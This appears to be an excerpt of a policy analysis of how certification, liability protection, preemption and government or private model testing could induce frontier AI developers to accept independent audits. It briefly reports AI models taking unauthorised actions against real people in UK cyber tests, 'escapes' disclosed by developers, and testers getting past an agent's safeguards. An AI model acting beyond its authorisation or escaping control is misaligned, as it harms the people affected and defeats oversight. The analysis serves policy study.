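*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify frontier developers that volunteer, under government oversight. Certified developers would be protected from tort liability (the duty to compensate people they harm) when customers misuse their models. Ball was then a fellow at Fathom, a nonprofit that turned the idea into model legislation. Fathom's version would give a certified developer a rebuttable presumption that it had met a heightened standard of care, according to Digital Watch's *Who Watches the Watchers Building Trust in AI Governance*.

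Supporters argue that developers understand AI systems better than legislators do, and that rules written into law go out of date quickly. Private verifiers could update their tests more often and compete to improve them. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* predicts that developers will volunteer for "a trusted signal" as well as for legal clarity. The signal could also have commercial value. Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy chief who now runs a nonprofit that promotes audits, told Fortune (2026) that large companies might demand audits of the models they buy.

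### One lawsuit under three rules

Suppose criminals use an AI model to write software that shuts down a group of hospitals and causes $1 billion in damage. The hospitals sue the developer for negligence, arguing that it released the model without adequate safeguards. Before the release, the chance of such an attack was 10 per cent, and a safeguard costing $30 million would have prevented it. The safeguard was worth buying because it would have avoided an average of $100 million in damage. This table uses invented figures for the hospitals' chances of winning.

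| Rule | Hospitals' chance of winning | Developer's expected liability before release | Does the developer save money by adding the safeguard? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No protection | 40% | $40 million | Yes |
| Rebuttable presumption of care | 20% | $20 million | No |
| Full immunity | 0% | $0 | No |

The IVO can still secure the safeguard by requiring it for certification. Legal protection gives the developer less to fear from a lawsuit, so the IVO's role becomes more important. This could be an improvement, since an IVO can act before anyone is hurt and courts usually act afterwards. But if the IVO misses the problem, the hospitals are less likely to recover their losses, and under full immunity they recover nothing.

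How much a presumption helps the developer depends on its wording. In an ordinary negligence case, the hospitals already have to prove that the developer was careless, so a presumption that disappears once they produce some evidence of carelessness would add little. A presumption they could overcome only with "clear and convincing" evidence, a stricter standard than the usual one in civil cases, would help the developer much more.

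If certification cost $5 million, a developer would pay for a presumption that saved it $20 million. But if it could hide a failed test from the IVO and keep the presumption, the benefit would give it no reason to be honest. A legislature could withdraw the protection from developers that conceal test results or ignore the IVO's recommendations, and exclude risks that the IVO had never examined. These conditions would give the hospitals' lawyers a strong reason to search the developer's records for a breach, which would make concealment riskier. The EPA's Audit Policy attaches similar conditions to its discount.

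### How SB 813 lost its liability protection

Fathom sponsored California's SB 813, which was introduced in February 2025. The original bill would have shielded developers from tort liability if they met the standards of a private organisation accredited by the state attorney general, according to *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, an essay from the legal think tank LawAI. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* describes the protection as a legal presumption.

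By January 2026 the bill proposed a state commission on AI standards (Office of Senate Floor Analyses, *SB 813*, 2026). Under the June version, the commission would have seven members and write two sets of standards. The minimum standard would test whether an AI system obeyed state law, and the advanced standard would identify systems that went well beyond it. IVOs would specialise in the advanced standard. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 1 July, *SB 813* (2026), lists no advantage in court among the June version's terms. The committee then proposed a modest one, a clause allowing courts to consider an audit as evidence.

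The final bill kept that clause but dropped the commission and the two sets of standards. Governor Newsom signed it on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text, which provides that in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit under a recognised standard is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action". The law does not shield developers from liability or create a presumption in their favour.

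In the hospital case, the developer could show the court that an auditor had examined its safeguards. The hospitals could reply that the audit was superficial, or use its findings against the developer. Courts often already consider whether a defendant followed industry standards, so the clause may only confirm what a judge would have allowed. The clause is also loosely connected to the rest of the law. It covers any audit that follows a recognised standard, even if an IVO did not carry it out, and it does not require a good result.

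SB 813 doesn't require any developer to hire an IVO. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. McNerney's office, calls it a voluntary framework and says it starts on 1 January. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to decide how organisations will apply for IVO status, which ones qualify and when they should lose it. An IVO may charge the developer it assesses market rates, but its fee can't depend on the result.

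Newsom signed AB 1405 the same day. It creates a state registry of AI auditors, with standards for their independence, transparency and integrity, according to CIO Dive. The two laws may matter more for future mandates than for the benefit they offer now. The Assembly committee found that the legislature had removed compulsory audits from several California bills, including SB 53. Trade groups including CCIA had objected that the AI auditing profession was "virtually non-existent" and had no common standards. A state registry and approved verifiers would weaken that objection.

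The main benefit disappeared before anyone could test it, so California can't show whether legal protection attracts developers or makes them safer.

### Connecticut's pilot and Illinois's mandate

Connecticut's 2026 AI law, SB 5, creates a multi-year pilot in which the state's consumer-protection department may approve up to five independent verification organizations (IVOs). LawAI reports that certification by an IVO would help a company in court without entirely shielding it from liability. The pilot could show whether developers will volunteer for certification in return for partial legal protection. It will be harder to learn whether certification makes them safer, because careful developers may be the first to apply.

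TechNet, a technology trade group, warned the California committee that states were designing similar schemes with different assumptions, and also cited a bill in Ohio. A developer might pass an assessment in Connecticut and find that another state did not recognise it. If each certificate helps only in one state's courts, it is less useful to a company whose models are used in all fifty states.

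Illinois made audits compulsory and seems to give developers nothing in return. The California committee's summary of SB 315, the bill that became the Illinois act, covers what auditors can see, what they must report and who receives the results, but mentions no protection in court or lower penalty for a developer that passes. OpenAI and Anthropic publicly supported the bill anyway.

Their support suggests that at least two leading developers will accept audits without a reward. They may have had other motives, since large companies can afford audits more easily than smaller rivals can, and both developers may have expected Congress to replace state rules before the audits began. Still, lawmakers who want to offer a liability shield in exchange for audits should first explain why Illinois didn't need one.

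Anthropic has since asked for more than Illinois requires. In a June 2026 essay that the committee quotes, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for mandatory testing by outside experts and for a power to block the release of models that fail.

### What the FRONTIER Act would require

The main federal proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced in the House on 23 July 2026. It grew out of a much broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, which they released on 4 June. The *FRONTIER Act* divides developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers below it.

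| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties added |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Any company that has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years | Register, publish and follow a safety framework, and pay for an annual audit |
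| Very large frontier developer | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending over three years | Hire a licensed IVO for continuous assessment |

The FRONTIER Act's middle tier would cover a start-up that spends heavily on training but has revenue below the $500 million threshold for the heaviest duties under state law.

In the annual audit, the auditor checks whether the developer followed its own framework. In the continuous assessment, the IVO checks whether the framework and the safeguards are good enough, which the bill defines as making a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Nobody has an agreed way to weigh a model's benefits against a small chance of disaster. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, a Fathom opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, compares independent verification to a crash test, but the comparison is too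 favorable to the bill because a crash test has a measured standard that a car either meets or fails.

An IVO would work like this:

1. It gets access to the developer's staff, systems and unredacted records, including those on models in use only inside the company.
2. At least every six months, it sends the developer and the Commerce Department a report on weaknesses and how to correct them.
3. The developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or intends to do.
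4. The IVO gives its opinion of that response within seven days, and the developer sends the Commerce Department a summary with the opinion.
5. If the IVO concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, a provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90 days, and renewal would require a new finding. A developer that disobeyed could face a penalty of up to $10 million per violation per day.

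Most other violations would cost up to $1 million a day, and failing to register would cost $10,000 a day. A 90-day violation could bring a fine of $90 million. With the values for p and q from the first section, a fine that size would deter breaches worth up to about $40 million, far more than a single fine under the state laws could.

The bill would penalize a developer for refusing the IVO access, missing a deadline or misleading the Commerce Department about its response. But it sets no separate penalty for rejecting the IVO's advice, unless the problem becomes an imminent catastrophic risk. The department's rules could specify when a correction is compulsory, and a developer that broke its own framework would still face the daily fine.

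The bill gives immunity from lawsuits only to the IVO. If a model the IVO had assessed caused the attack on the hospitals, the hospitals could not sue it for a careless assessment. Only people who suffered serious physical injury, or the families of those who died, could sue it, and they would have to prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence. This immunity may be necessary to persuade small organisations to assess models that could do billions of dollars of damage, but it also removes one of their reasons to be careful. The Commerce Department would have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards, unless the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

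### Preemption as the benefit for industry

Section 9 was the most valuable part of the July bill for developers. It would have barred states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning audits and verification, incident reporting, or transparency about catastrophic risk. Despite the word "new", Trahan's summary names the existing frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois as the clause's targets. States could still regulate companies that use AI, protect minors, set rules for their own purchases and apply general laws.

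Preemption would therefore not have given developers the protection that Ball proposed. The hospitals could presumably still have sued for negligence under state law.

The June draft would have stopped states for three years from regulating the development of AI models, whatever the subject. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reports that this would have displaced a California law on disclosing training data and parts of another on labelling AI-generated content. The July bill covered fewer subjects, but Trahan's summary mentions no expiry date.

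Reactions divided mainly over preemption:

- **Sponsors.** Obernolte said the bill would give developers "clear rules of the road", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).
- **Trade groups.** The Business Software Alliance and the Information Technology Industry Council supported the June draft, according to Hendrix (2026), in *Unpacking the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. CCIA wants a uniform national standard but was not among the nine organisations that Trahan's office quoted praising the July bill.
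- **Safety and labour groups.** Brad Carson of Americans for Responsible Innovation told Roll Call (2026) that the draft would turn the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". The head of the AFL-CIO, the main federation of American unions, also opposed preemption.
- **States.** In June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against the three-year freeze. They expected technology companies to use it in court to strike down state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

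CCIA's chief economist has estimated that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast notes that about $561 billion of this is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and that the figure depends on CCIA's own assumptions. The estimate dates from November 2025, before the FRONTIER Act existed, and concerns state AI laws in general. The Act would displace state rules on only three subjects, so it would deliver only part of any saving.

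Preemption is an odd incentive to comply because nobody can withhold it from a particular company. Every developer would escape the state rules, including one that lied to its IVO. Preemption could persuade the industry to stop opposing the bill, but once the bill became law, only inspections and penalties would give a developer a reason to comply.

Congress could make the benefit depend on compliance by exempting only developers with a current, satisfactory assessment from state rules. A developer that failed its assessment would have to follow state laws as well as the federal one until it corrected the problem. This would be awkward to run, since states would have to keep enforcement staff for rules that might apply to only one company for a few months. It would also give IVOs great power over their clients.

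Developers may also hope to get preemption without accepting audits. A December 2025 executive order told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Federal Trade Commission has proposed a policy statement that some of these laws conflict with federal law. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, argues that neither the president nor the commission can displace state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). Political pressure has sometimes been enough, as when a Utah bill on frontier AI died in the state senate this year after the White House called it "unfixable". The more likely such efforts seem to succeed, the less developers will concede to Congress in exchange for preemption.

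### The change to floor preemption

On 19 November, Trahan released a summary of a revised bill with floor preemption, which would override weaker state laws but leave more protective ones in force. Broadband Breakfast reported ten days later that she had not published the full text.

If the federal requirements were only a floor, developers would lose the benefit of uniform rules, because a floor overrides less demanding state rules but leaves stricter ones in force. For example, the July bill requires developers to report incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days. A floor would override California's deadline, but a developer that met the federal deadline would meet California's anyway, so the change would save it at most a duplicate form. If New York later shortened its own 72-hour deadline to 24 hours, the developer would have to meet the shorter deadline.

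Courts would also have to decide whether a state law is more protective than the federal one. A state might require developers to report more kinds of incident but give them more time to do it. If courts compared whole laws, the state law might survive, but if they compared each provision separately, developers would have to follow a mixture of state and federal rules. Either approach could lead to years of litigation, which is part of what the industry wanted to avoid.

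Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the revised bill would also expand incident reporting and add audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

On the panel that Keith covered, Alan Butler, the head of EPIC, offered a possible compromise: Congress could match the strongest state protections in a national law, and courts could settle any direct conflicts between that law and state rules. This would give developers something close to a common standard, though a strict one. Schruers of CCIA said on the same panel that preemption "for its own sake" was not the objective. That leaves room for a strict national standard if states stop adding to it, but a law that set only a minimum would let them keep adding requirements.

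### The bill after the midterm elections

In September, Obernolte hoped for a committee hearing in November and a vote by the full House in December. Democrats have since won the midterm elections and will control both chambers from January, by at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed by then, it will lapse and a member of Congress would have to reintroduce it.

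House Democrats could pass Trahan's version without Republican votes. In the Senate, most bills need 60 votes to overcome a filibuster, so Democrats would need at least four Republicans. President Trump could also veto the bill, and Democrats are well short of the two-thirds majorities needed to override him. The White House has asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", and a law that leaves stricter state rules in place hardly fits that description.

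Full preemption would be the obvious way to win Republican votes, but it might lose Democratic ones. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ten-year moratorium on state AI laws. That proposal offered no federal safety duties in return, so the result doesn't show how senators would vote on a bill that did. Audits may be less divisive than preemption. Saxena reports that Sam Liccardo, a Democratic congressman from Silicon Valley, said large developers and safety advocates both supported disclosure and outside audits.

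### Who should choose and pay the verifier

LawAI's essay objects that, under most of these schemes, developers would usually choose and pay the organisations that assess them. A strict IVO could lose its clients to a lenient one. Banning fees that depend on the result does not solve this, because the developer can still decline to renew the contract. The problem is worse in the frontier market because only a few companies would meet the FRONTIER Act's highest threshold, and an IVO with two clients of equal size would lose half its income if one left.

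LawAI would instead require developers to carry liability insurance, for much the same reason as Trout. An insurer that underestimates a risk has to pay for the damage, whereas an IVO that made the same mistake under the FRONTIER Act would be immune from almost all lawsuits.

The best reply is that insurers would need something like an IVO themselves. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* argues that insurers can't see which models their customers run, how customers govern them, or whether their claimed risk controls exist, so insurers can't price the risk. The cyber insurance market took about 20 years to mature, and even then insurers had no system for verifying their customers' defences. Requiring developers to buy insurance would not by itself give insurers this information, and Trout doubts that the market would offer much more than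 $500 million of cover.

An insurer could hire the IVO, which would then answer to a company that loses money when an assessment is too lenient. A pooled fund would deal with the conflict of interest sooner, because not enough insurers are willing to sell the cover yet. Anthropic has proposed government or pooled funding so that evaluators don't depend on any one developer, according to the California committee's summary. The FRONTIER Act already charges large developers a fee to cover the cost of registration. Congress could fund verification in the same way and have the Commerce Department assign an IVO to each developer, so that a strict IVO would not lose its client.

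## Government and shared model testing as a service to developers

The FRONTIER Act would leave most testing of AI models to licensed private verifiers. The American and British governments also test models themselves, under voluntary agreements with developers, and tell the developers what they find. This testing is the closest equivalent in AI to the services the Fed offered its member banks. Those services did not keep banks from leaving when they had a better alternative. Testing can work as an inducement only if it gives developers something they can't produce themselves or buy elsewhere.

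### What a developer can't produce itself

Testing that draws on secret knowledge is the clearest candidate for a service that government could offer developers. If a developer wants to know whether its model could help someone build a nuclear weapon, the people who know the answer may not be free to share it. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the American nuclear arsenal, to build a classifier, a program that looks for signs of nuclear misuse in conversations with Anthropic's Claude models. According to Anthropic's *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, early data suggested the classifier worked well on real conversations. Anthropic planned to share the approach through an industry body so that other developers could build similar safeguards with the agency.

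Secure facilities matter mainly because they allow tests that draw on classified knowledge. A developer with billions in revenue could build a room that meets government security rules, but it could not write the classified test questions itself.

Outsiders also find mistakes that a developer's own staff miss. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how American government testers examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks on websites for its user. They found two security flaws that at first looked useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. The testers then got past those protections about half the time, which could have let an attacker impersonate the user on other websites. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day. British testers sent OpenAI more than a dozen reports of weaknesses in its safeguards against biological misuse,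 alongside more than 5,000 hours of other testing. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) credits government testers with an attack that led the company to redesign its safeguards instead of fixing a single flaw.

The companies wrote these accounts themselves and had reason to flatter governments that might one day regulate them. The findings are probably still real, because the companies had little reason to invent flaws in their own products. Most of the findings seem to have depended more on skilled people with unusually deep access than on state secrets, and a private evaluator can also employ skilled people.

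A government could also compare a model with its rivals. In November 2024 the American and British institutes released their first joint evaluation, of an updated Claude 3.5 Sonnet. FedScoop's *Anthropic model subject of first joint evaluation* reports that they used two OpenAI models as reference points. Both OpenAI models were already available to customers, so Anthropic could have made the comparison itself. Only a government with access to several developers' unreleased models could compare those models with each other, but each developer would object to its rivals seeing the result.

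Customers may trust a government's test results more than a developer's. When Microsoft signed testing agreements in both countries, its chief responsible AI officer, Natasha Crampton, said that rigorous testing was essential to building trust, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin to review AI models from Google, Microsoft, xAI*. However, customers need to see the results to rely on them, and the American testing centre has stopped publishing its research.

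Finally, one test might satisfy several authorities. In February 2025 the American institute chose Scale AI to run tests that the two would design together. Developers of any size could test a model once and, if they wished, share the results with institutes in ten countries, according to Scale AI's *Scale Selected as First Independent Evaluator for US AISI*. But nobody is obliged to accept a shared result, and neither the American nor the British institute is a regulator. Developers would save much more if a regulator such as the EU's AI Office agreed to count the test. Signatories to the EU's Code of Practice already commit to giving outside evaluators "appropriate" access (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, 2026), and a shared test could count towards that commitment.

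### The American testing centre

The American body began in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). In 2026 it became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), a name that uses "super intelligence," the president's preferred term for AI.

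The US government signed its first model testing agreements in August 2024, with Anthropic and OpenAI, and planned to give them feedback on possible safety improvements. On 5 May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, bringing the total to five companies, not including Meta. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic had renegotiated their agreements to match the administration's priorities.

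NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* describes an exchange in which developers let CAISI test their models before and after release. Developers often supply versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, so that testers can see what the model itself can do. Officials from other agencies may take part, and some tests can happen in classified settings. The government learns what the models can do and how American AI compares with that of other countries, and developers get information they can use to improve their products. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers were therefore willing to take part, but the count doesn't measure how often a test led to changes in a model.

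The centre has since become less dependable. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported in November that the centre had no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year. One director lost the job within days in April, and the next resigned after a few months. Two former officials said the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that officials could alter or suppress the centre's findings to suit the technology industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring it more money. Congress has not given the centre a permanent legal basis, so a later administration could close it. This instability makes the service hard for companies to plan around, as with the cybersecurity protections that keep expiring.

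OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the centre more money and support. Its *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* argues that no state can fully match the expertise, resources and access that federal testing requires. OpenAI also wants a single national regime, so this is partly an argument against state rules. But OpenAI could have made that argument without asking for a bigger centre, which suggests that it also sees value in the centre itself.

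### The British institute and the model it did not get

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) has a budget of roughly $80 million a year, about eight times that of the American centre. It says its work with developers is meant to help governments understand AI's risks and to help developers make their systems more secure.

OpenAI gave the institute prototypes of its safeguards, its internal policy on biological misuse, and models with some protections removed. The institute would find a weakness, OpenAI would strengthen the safeguard, and the institute would test it again. The two teams met about once a week between May and August 2025. By the end, the institute considered the safeguards substantially stronger.

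| | American centre | British institute |
|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | Voluntary agreements | Voluntary agreements |
| Developers taking part | OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, among others |
| What it can offer | Feedback, security flaws, classified tests | Feedback, security flaws, repeated rounds of testing |
| Annual budget | $10 million | About $80 million |
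| Main weakness in 2026 | Unstable leadership, no published results | A developer withheld a new model |

In September 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 to approved partners without first giving it to the institute. This was the first time the institute had missed a pre-release test of an Anthropic model, according to IT Pro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body*, which drew on a Financial Times report. The institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release the previous week. Later that month, *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) covered reports that neither company would give the institute its next models.

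Anthropic hasn't explained why it kept Mythos 5.1 from British pre-release testing. It limits the model to selected American organisations because the model can do sensitive cybersecurity and biology work. But Ticong (2026), in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing*, notes that the British institute had tested Mythos 5 despite a similar restriction. Weeks before Mythos 5.1's release, the institute reported that models had taken 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations in its cyber tests, and that Mythos 5 had taken 17 of them. Nobody has shown that the report affected Anthropic's decision.

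Whatever the reason, Anthropic could do without the British test. It apparently faced no legal penalty for going without it, and several American organisations had tested the model instead. The UK government had more reason to worry about losing access to the model than Anthropic had about losing the test, which is a poor bargaining position for a government that wants to use testing as a reward.

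### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed an order on 2 June 2026 that set up a second American testing scheme, concerned with hacking. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), told officials to design a voluntary process within 60 days. It has three steps:

1. A developer asks the government whether a model under development counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic espionage and protects government networks, decides this with a classified test of the model's hacking ability.
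2. If the model is covered, the developer gives the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, for example operators of critical infrastructure that could use the model to find weaknesses in their own systems.

Confidentiality, security and intellectual-property terms protect the developer while the government has the model. These terms are necessary, but they only reduce a risk that the developer would not face if it didn't participate, so in the participation condition they lower C without raising V.

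The role in choosing partners is a limited benefit to developers because they could already choose who got a model first, and Anthropic was doing so through its own programme. The order mainly gives the government a say in that choice. The classified test is more valuable, but the order promises to share assessments with developers only "as appropriate", so a developer could hand over a model and learn little more than that it is covered.

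The order also states that nothing in the section on frontier models authorises a mandatory licence or permit for new models. Developers wanted that assurance, but it rules out one of the strongest rewards that regulators have, which is approval to sell a product. A drug company runs the trials the FDA requires because it can't sell the drug otherwise. Without a licence requirement, the government also can't reward AI developers with faster approval.

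Developers seem to regard the government's access period as a burden. According to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a May draft allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials had pushed for 14. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider whether their release schedules should account for the 30 days. Evaluators usually want more time. Charnock and colleagues report that the British institute and Apollo Research, a private evaluator, each had less than a week with one Anthropic model in 2025.

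The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) lists closer security cooperation with the government as the possible gain for developers that take part. Developers might also face probing questions about how they built and tested the model, and government systems holding sensitive details about models could attract attackers.

Developers may also have joined the scheme for fear of export controls. In the same month that the president signed the order, his administration imposed controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that effectively took them off the market. *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the administration allowed them back after working with Anthropic on security. The order contains no penalty for staying out, but a developer that had just seen this happen might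 submit its next model to avoid the same treatment. In the earlier model, that fear counts towards the backstop B. It makes it impossible to tell how much participation is due to the value of the tests.

### The unpublished framework

A White House official said the framework implementing the order was complete by the 1 August deadline. The administration decided not to publish it. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*. On 4 August, officials reviewed the framework with companies including those three, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. Forlini's sources said smaller companies also attended. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, cites a source who said only a handful of companies were present when officials discussed the framework itself.

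It reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose a national security risk, although Nolan's source said officials had not clearly defined "state of the art" or "national security risk". Models with open weights, which anyone can download and run, appear to be left out. Facing fewer obstacles might help smaller developers catch up. But some developers of open models fear falling behind, because customers might come to prefer closed models that look "government-approved". They also can't prepare for a test whose rules they haven't seen, and worry that a few large companies are shaping rules for the whole market.

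Their complaint suggests that government testing could be valuable as a mark of quality, even though the order doesn't offer one. It also shows a danger of using the tests as a reward, since a benefit that only the largest developers can earn gives them an advantage over competitors who weren't offered it.

*Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026), from the science policy nonprofit the Federation of American Scientists, objects that nobody has published the criteria for choosing the partners who receive early access. It also objects that the NSA both sets the standard for a covered model and decides which models meet it, so no outsider can catch its mistakes. The federation suggests having federally funded research centres assess the models. These centres have secure facilities and don't depend on developers for money.

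### Private evaluators as a substitute

After the escapes and attacks that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, both companies turned to private evaluators. In September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei pledged to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI's Sam Altman quickly backed the idea. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on 29 September. The signatories promised to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026).

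The best-known evaluators are small organisations such as METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. CNBC's *AI's quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that the pledges did not specify who would pay the evaluators, how much they would see or whom they would report to. In October OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believed the real reason was how they had communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this and said it was finalising contracts with outside assessors.

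Private evaluators can supply much of what made the government tests useful in 2025, including an outside view of the system, repeated testing and some credibility for the results, but they normally can't supply classified knowledge. Developers also have more control over private evaluators, since they can limit what an evaluator sees or stop working with it. That control makes developers more comfortable with private testing, but it also makes the results less convincing to others.

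Even a good evaluator can offer only limited assurance. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that test results apply outside the settings tested. A customer should therefore treat a clean result as modest evidence, whether it comes from a government or from METR.

### A clearinghouse to assign auditors

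The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a federal clearinghouse to avoid the conflict of interest that arises when developers choose their own auditors. The clearinghouse would accredit private auditors against minimum standards and assign one to each audit. Developers that opted in would pay a fee towards the cost, which would also help new auditing firms get started.

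The cost would be small for the largest developers. If the five companies that had agreements with CAISI in May 2026 shared its $10 million budget equally, each would pay $2 million. If they shared a budget the size of Britain's, each would pay about $16 million, which is less than 0.03 per cent of Anthropic's annualised revenue in July. A flat fee of that size would be much harder on a start-up, so a fair scheme would have to charge according to revenue.

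The harder problem is that the fee is optional. Paying it would get a developer a result that outsiders are more likely to believe, because the developer didn't choose the auditor. This should appeal most to developers that expect to do well. If the results were public and customers cared about them, people would begin to suspect that developers that stayed out had something to hide. If the results were confidential, a developer could stay out without looking any worse, and would keep its money and its choice of auditor. Publishing even a short summary of each audit would therefore make the scheme much more attractive, but it would put off the developers that most need an audit, so a mandate would be needed to cover them.

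An auditor's access to the model matters as much as its independence. Charnock and colleagues distinguish between auditors who can only put questions to a model, those who can see some of its inner workings, and those with full access who can also retrain it. Deeper access makes an auditor less likely to miss a dangerous capability, but it increases the risk of leaks and takes more of the developer's staff time. A clearinghouse would need to set minimum terms of access as well as minimum standards for auditors, because assigning an independent auditor who could only type questions into a finished product would achieve little.

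The federation prefers private auditors under federal oversight because recent Supreme Court rulings have weakened the independence of federal agencies. But the clearinghouse would be a federal body too, and the White House could pressure it just as easily. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* suggests that an independent nonprofit run a pooled fund instead, partly to avoid the antitrust problems that can arise when competitors share costs. This would keep the fund independent of both the government and individual developers, but a nonprofit could not compel a developer to open its systems.

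### What a test is worth to a large and a small developer

The value of a government test depends heavily on how long it delays a release. In this example, the large developer has $40 billion in annual revenue and its own testing staff, while the small one has neither. All figures are invented, and the values count only benefits the developer could not get as cheaply elsewhere.

| Millions of dollars per model | Large developer | Small developer |
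|---|---|---|
| Findings from classified tests | 20 | 2 |
| Savings on ordinary testing | 1 | 4 |
| A result that reassures customers | 5 | 3 |
| Staff time and security | −2 | −1 |
| **Net value with no delay** | **24** | **8** |
| Profit lost for each day of delay | 4 | 0.1 |
| **Net value with a 10-day delay** | **−16** | **7** |
| **Net value with a 30-day delay** | **−96** | **5** |

If the test causes no delay, the large developer gains more from it, mainly because a serious misuse of its model would be costly. But each day of delay costs it $4 million, less than 4 per cent of its daily revenue, so the test stops being worthwhile after six days. The small developer could wait 80 days before it lost money.

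Thirty days of government access would not necessarily delay a launch by 30 days, because the developer can finish its own testing, write documentation and prepare its computers for new customers at the same time. However, officials reportedly told companies to submit models that were nearly ready to launch, which leaves less of this work to do during the review. Nolan also cites reports that the developer's own employees would have limited access to the model during the review, which could slow down a company that uses its newest models in its own research.

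The test might also find a problem that delays the release. If there is a one in ten chance of a 90-day delay, the expected cost is $36 million for the large developer and $0.9 million for the small one. Such a delay may be the best outcome of testing for the public, but a developer that suspects its model will fail has a strong reason to avoid a voluntary test.

In this example, the small developer is more willing to use the service but less likely to get it. The federal framework reportedly covers only the most advanced closed models, which a small developer probably doesn't have. Most other models need less testing. The Scale AI arrangement was meant to open testing to smaller companies, since the institute's voluntary tests had until then been for large ones, according to FedScoop's *US AI Safety Institute taps Scale AI for model evaluation*. In July 2026 NIST also launched a programme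 that tests models on data their developers have never seen, which a developer can't easily arrange for itself. But ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) lists three image-analysis tasks to start with, in quantum science, genomics and public safety, and none of them would show whether a model can help with a cyberattack.

### Withdrawing tests from a developer that breaks the rules

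With the earlier values for p and q, the threat of losing tests worth $24 million would deter the large developer from breaches worth up to about $10.6 million. If testing delayed its releases by ten days, losing the service would instead save it $16 million per model.

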